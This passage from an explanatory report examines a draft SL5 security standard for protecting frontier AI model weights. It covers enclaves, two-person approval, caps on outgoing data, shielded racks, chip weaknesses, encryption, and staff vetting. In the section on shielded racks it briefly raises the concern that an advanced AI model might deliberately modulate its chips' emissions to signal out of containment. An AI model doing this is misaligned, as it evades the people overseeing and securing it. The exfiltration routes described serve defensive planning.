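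The training run may also need two people's approval. Each company decides which commands require this, but Thiergart and colleagues emphasise those that involve the weights or the keys protecting them. For operations on the weights, one of the two approvers must be a custodian. Each approver can hold part of a secret key, so neither can act alone. A thief with the researcher's password would still need to get a program through testing and deceive or recruit someone else.

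When the run ends, the results leave the enclave over a link whose hardware limits how much data can pass each second.

### The cap on outgoing data

The cap relies on the weights being large. At 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes to send. At 1 megabit a second, which is still enough to carry plenty of text, it takes about 93 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time to send a terabyte | Pages of text a second, at 3,000 characters each |
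|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 417,000 |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 4,170 |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 417 |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 42 |

The cap works even if nobody notices the theft, and a theft that takes three months gives the security team much longer to notice it. The draft doesn't set a limit, so each company has to choose one that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

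All this assumes that the useful outputs are much smaller than the weights. That is clearly true for a few hundred people reading results, but may not be for AI agents. If 10,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, at about four characters a token, together they produce 16 megabits a second. A link that fast could release a terabyte in less than six days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, summarising results before they leave, and moving the systems that need the most data into the enclave. If the outputs are still too large, the draft requires other controls but doesn't specify them.

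A thief could also shrink the weights by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut 93 days to 23 but usually makes a model somewhat worse. If a company kept the same model in ten enclaves, an attacker who had broken into all of them could take a tenth of the full-size weights from each and finish in just over nine days. A sensible limit therefore has to account for every copy of the model.

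The cap also has to cover every way out of the enclave. IAPS warns that thieves could send weights through the management network, which administrators use to control the servers, as well as through the main network. Weights could also leave on encrypted drives, which the draft allows staff to use for transfers too large for the link.

The cap gives research ideas almost no protection, since an attacker can send out a page of notes in about a fortieth of a second even at 1 megabit a second. Protecting ideas depends on the compartments that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend.

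### Shielded rooms and racks

The building rules for Red Zones come from ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a complete enclosure with soundproofing and radio shielding. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, in which case they must be shielded and impossible to open. The power supply needs its own conditioning equipment so that someone measuring the power line outside can't work out what the computers are doing. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, and the company has to remove or disable the wireless parts of its own equipment. Cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden.

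Servers that handle the protected weights also go in shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. This cuts a signal's power to a ten-billionth and its field strength to a hundred-thousandth. In open air, an eavesdropper would have to move 100,000 times further away for the signal to weaken as much.

This is far more than most published experiments would call for. The racks provide 39 decibels more reduction, a factor of about 8,000 in power, than Kuhn calculated for a screen with an eavesdropper 30 metres away. The frequency range covers Wi-Fi and the signals that researchers have used to read HDMI cables, but not sound or light. A badly fitted door or cable could also let out much more than the specification allows.

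It is doubtful whether the racks need to be this good. They stand inside a room that is already shielded, and the best published attempt to recover weights from a desktop graphics chip at 1 metre was not yet practical. A second reason for the racks, according to Thiergart and colleagues, is that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its chips' emissions to send messages out. They leave open whether a weaker specification would be enough.

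The task force also hasn't decided on the TEMPEST zone classification for Red Zones. Governments use such classifications to match equipment to its location, based on how much the building and the distance to uncontrolled ground weaken a signal. Until it does, a company can't be sure how much land it has to control around the building or which equipment it can use inside. The draft refers companies to a 1992 NSA document on laboratory tests, but the government still withholds the emission limits for protected equipment, so a company would probably need official help to find out whether it had passed.

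The task force is still working on these rules. NIST (2026) lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, at its July workshop. The talk is on a version of ICD 705 for AI data centres that covers emanations.

Under the draft, a company's own chief security officer or site manager certifies the building, whereas a government facility would need official accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this provides meaningful assurance. An officer may be reluctant to fail a building on which their employer has just spent a large sum.

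### Hardware rules and the gap in today's chips

For most hardware, the draft adopts NIST's supply-chain guidance. A company has to inspect important components before using them and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, electrical tests and materials analysis. It should buy from several suppliers where it can, keep lists of approved manufacturers and make its suppliers impose the same rules on their subcontractors.

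Inspection can work well against added parts. X-rays exposed the Soviet implants in the Moscow embassy's typewriters, and careful inspection might also find implants like those the NSA put into intercepted equipment. A change inside a modern chip is much harder to see, so the draft also asks chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, which customers can do little to check.

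Few companies make AI chips, so it is difficult to buy them from several suppliers. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from a US think tank, points out that having so few chipmakers also weakens a buyer's bargaining power. The draft allows other precautions where buyers have no choice of supplier.

Hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). During repairs in a Weight Enclave, someone would have to inspect the replacement parts and escort any technician without the top clearance.

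In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues mainly criticize current chips for depending too much on the server around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on security features of the server's main processor to keep other programs out of the chips' memory and to check the chips' code. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to do both itself, so that it can protect the weights even if an attacker takes over the server. They also want chips to encrypt the data they send one another and to resist physical tampering, perhaps by erasing their secrets when someone opens them. The TEE.fail attack on confidential computing shows why physical protection matters.

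Signed code leaves another gap. A chip might be allowed to copy a block of numbers, round them and write out a result, since these are normal steps in running a model. An attacker who controls the server could arrange these steps to copy the weights into the output. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

The chip's firmware could accept only approved sequences of steps, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Alternatively, companies could merge the steps into larger blocks that engineers have checked for leaks. This would not require the chip makers' help, but it would make the companies' software more complicated. Until one of these approaches works, the cap on outgoing data would at least slow the theft.

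New chip features take years because the maker has to include them before sending the design to the factory. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, so design of the necessary chips would have to be under way already or start very soon. The draft lists their availability as an open question.

### When the encryption may be weak

The SL5 network can include several sites. Traffic between them has to pass through two encryption devices from different companies, so a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic. Cables that carry enclave traffic outside a Red Zone also need a hardened conduit with alarms, even though the traffic is encrypted.

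On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company's tests of unreleased models had revealed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, not in one company's product. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

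They also say the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics and designed to resist future quantum computers. Both companies had expected the switch to these standards to take several years. They now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027 and to switch their critical systems earlier.

On December 2 the NSA and two other government bodies said that discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography in use, but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. In its guidance, the NSA told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use.

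Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Soghoian (2026) complained in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* on December 4 that NIST had published only one short statement without technical details, and that academic cryptographers had mostly stayed silent. The government's assessment somewhat supports the companies' account, but officials consulted the companies in making it. Both companies are bringing forward a large and expensive project, which suggests they take their own findings seriously.

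These weaknesses are a bigger concern than those reported in Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), none of which affected a system in use. One of those was in HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Since post-quantum designs can have weaknesses too, the new standards will need continued testing.

The December findings show that using two suppliers doesn't fully protect an SL5 facility, because an attacker can get through both devices if they use the same weak algorithm. The draft specifies a testing level for the devices but doesn't require post-quantum algorithms, and it would be sensible for the next version to require them. A state that taps cables can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once it has a method, so switching to post-quantum algorithms in 2027 won't protect anything recorded before then.

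The findings may also affect signatures, but it is unclear whether they would let an attacker forge one. If an attacker could, the rule that an enclave runs only signed code would offer little protection. Chips would be especially hard to fix because they check firmware with keys that the manufacturer builds in.

### What RAND, NIST and the laboratories promise

FAI's study found that the most common security standards were not written for AI training. Outside classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against emanations. They also don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. A thief could steal one of these portable copies instead of the finished model.

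RAND presented an SL3 standard at NIST's July workshop. The agenda lists only the title and the speaker, Jair Aguirre. A company that met SL3 would have no grounds to claim protection from an ordinary state operation. RAND's standard may still be the more useful document for now, because the leading laboratories have reportedly not got past SL3.

NIST's own draft, SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, July 2026), names states among the likely attackers but doesn't set a level of attack that a data centre should withstand. It covers only the computing systems and leaves buildings, power, suppliers and staff to a related project. Much of it deals with data centres where several customers share the same machines, whereas the SL5 draft is written for a laboratory protecting its own models.

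The NIST draft is also milder. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, it recommends close monitoring of the gateway through which users reach a model, repeated identity checks, confidential computing and human approval before a new model goes into use. For now, companies don't have to follow it, but Wiley expects the final version could be written into government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

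The laboratories' published security commitments have mostly been below SL5. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These findings are more than a year old, and the companies may have changed their plans.

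Anthropic has already adopted early versions of two ideas in the SL5 draft. In May 2025 it announced limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, and a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It said these protections were mainly meant for attackers other than states. Its risk report of August 2026 still treated states with new zero-days as out of scope. In the December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they have "tightened security" around their most capable models, but they don't explain how or claim that this would stop a state.

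No leading laboratory appears to have publicly promised to reach SL5 by a particular date. The task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but isn't asking them to commit to a date. Even that may be too late to protect a company whose AI does nearly all of its AI research, which is the draft's main purpose. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project's own web page, says that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after that kind of AI.

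### Research speed, cost and vetting

Many researchers would find an SL5 facility slow to work in, because every change in the enclave needs testing and a signature. They are used to changing a few lines of code and rerunning it within a minute. The rules would be particularly hard on people who study what happens inside a model, because their work is exploratory and needs direct access to the weights. Some of it is safety research, so the rules could delay work that makes the model itself safer.

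The draft addresses this by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclave. Researchers can experiment quickly on less sensitive models elsewhere in the network and bring only finished programs to the strongest model. This is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much research slows after a company switches. A laboratory could measure this fairly cheaply by having one team work under the enclave rules for a few months.

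Cost is harder to assess because the draft gives no total. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions of dollars doesn't separate the security from the building and the chips. IAPS reported that companies were planning to spend hundreds of billions a year, mostly on AI data centres, so the largest could probably afford it. IAPS also argues that security costs less if a company includes it from the start, so there is good reason to plan shielding and separate networks before construction. Planning early doesn't reduce the running costs of escorts, code reviewers and repeated inspections.

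Vetting is the weakest part of the design. The draft has employees fill in a private version of the US government's security clearance form, which the company checks against sources lawfully open to a private employer. For the two highest clearances, the company also interviews candidates and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. But a company can't search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts with a foreign service. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also restrict how closely it can monitor staff, and the task force has not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens.

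Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting may not be enough and that companies may need government help or new laws. Nevo points to the US nuclear regulator's rules as a precedent. In the meantime, the two-person rule and the cap limit the damage that one disloyal employee can do. They help less if a state recruits two people, or if the second approver is busy and signs whatever a trusted colleague asks for.

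### Training at several sites

The largest training runs can need more electricity than one site can supply. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together almost in real time. They warn that attackers could intercept the traffic.

The SL5 draft doesn't allow this. Each enclave has to stay in one building, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave. Sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates, which can be as large as the model. Under the cap of 1 megabit a second, sending a single one-terabyte update would take 93 days, as long as stealing the weights. Large updates therefore have to travel on encrypted drives.

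Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange of drives a day, but they call this speculative and accept that their rules may make training across several sites infeasible. They ask whether a long-distance link with several encryption devices could ever be safe enough. The December findings are a reason for caution, at least until the companies have switched to post-quantum encryption. A laboratory that can't fit its training on one large site would have to train a smaller model or fail to meet this part of the standard.

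### Models that have to serve customers

A model on an air-gapped network can't serve customers over the internet. Thiergart and colleagues reply that the standard is meant for a time when a laboratory's best model earns more from research inside the company than from serving customers. That time may come, but a company that depends on selling access to its best model could hardly adopt the design today.

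RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a partial solution, a data centre that runs finished models but doesn't train them. It would use data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that the most important components behave as designed. RAND says companies could build such a centre to SL5 now with proven technology. That is more optimistic than Nevo's judgement a year earlier that no existing facility or plan was good enough. But RAND's next step is detailed design and prototypes, so its claim is untested too.

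RAND's proposed centre would have limited connections and software that rarely changes. RAND accepts that these restrictions make it unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. No building can stop distillation, because customers have to receive the model's answers. A company can limit how many answers each customer gets and watch for suspicious patterns, but a determined state could spread its questions over many accounts.

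A company could instead keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell access to a weaker one from ordinary data centres. This fits the draft, which applies its strictest rules only to models above a threshold the company chooses. But the company would have a commercial reason to set the threshold high. The model it sold would also be less protected, and could still be well worth stealing.
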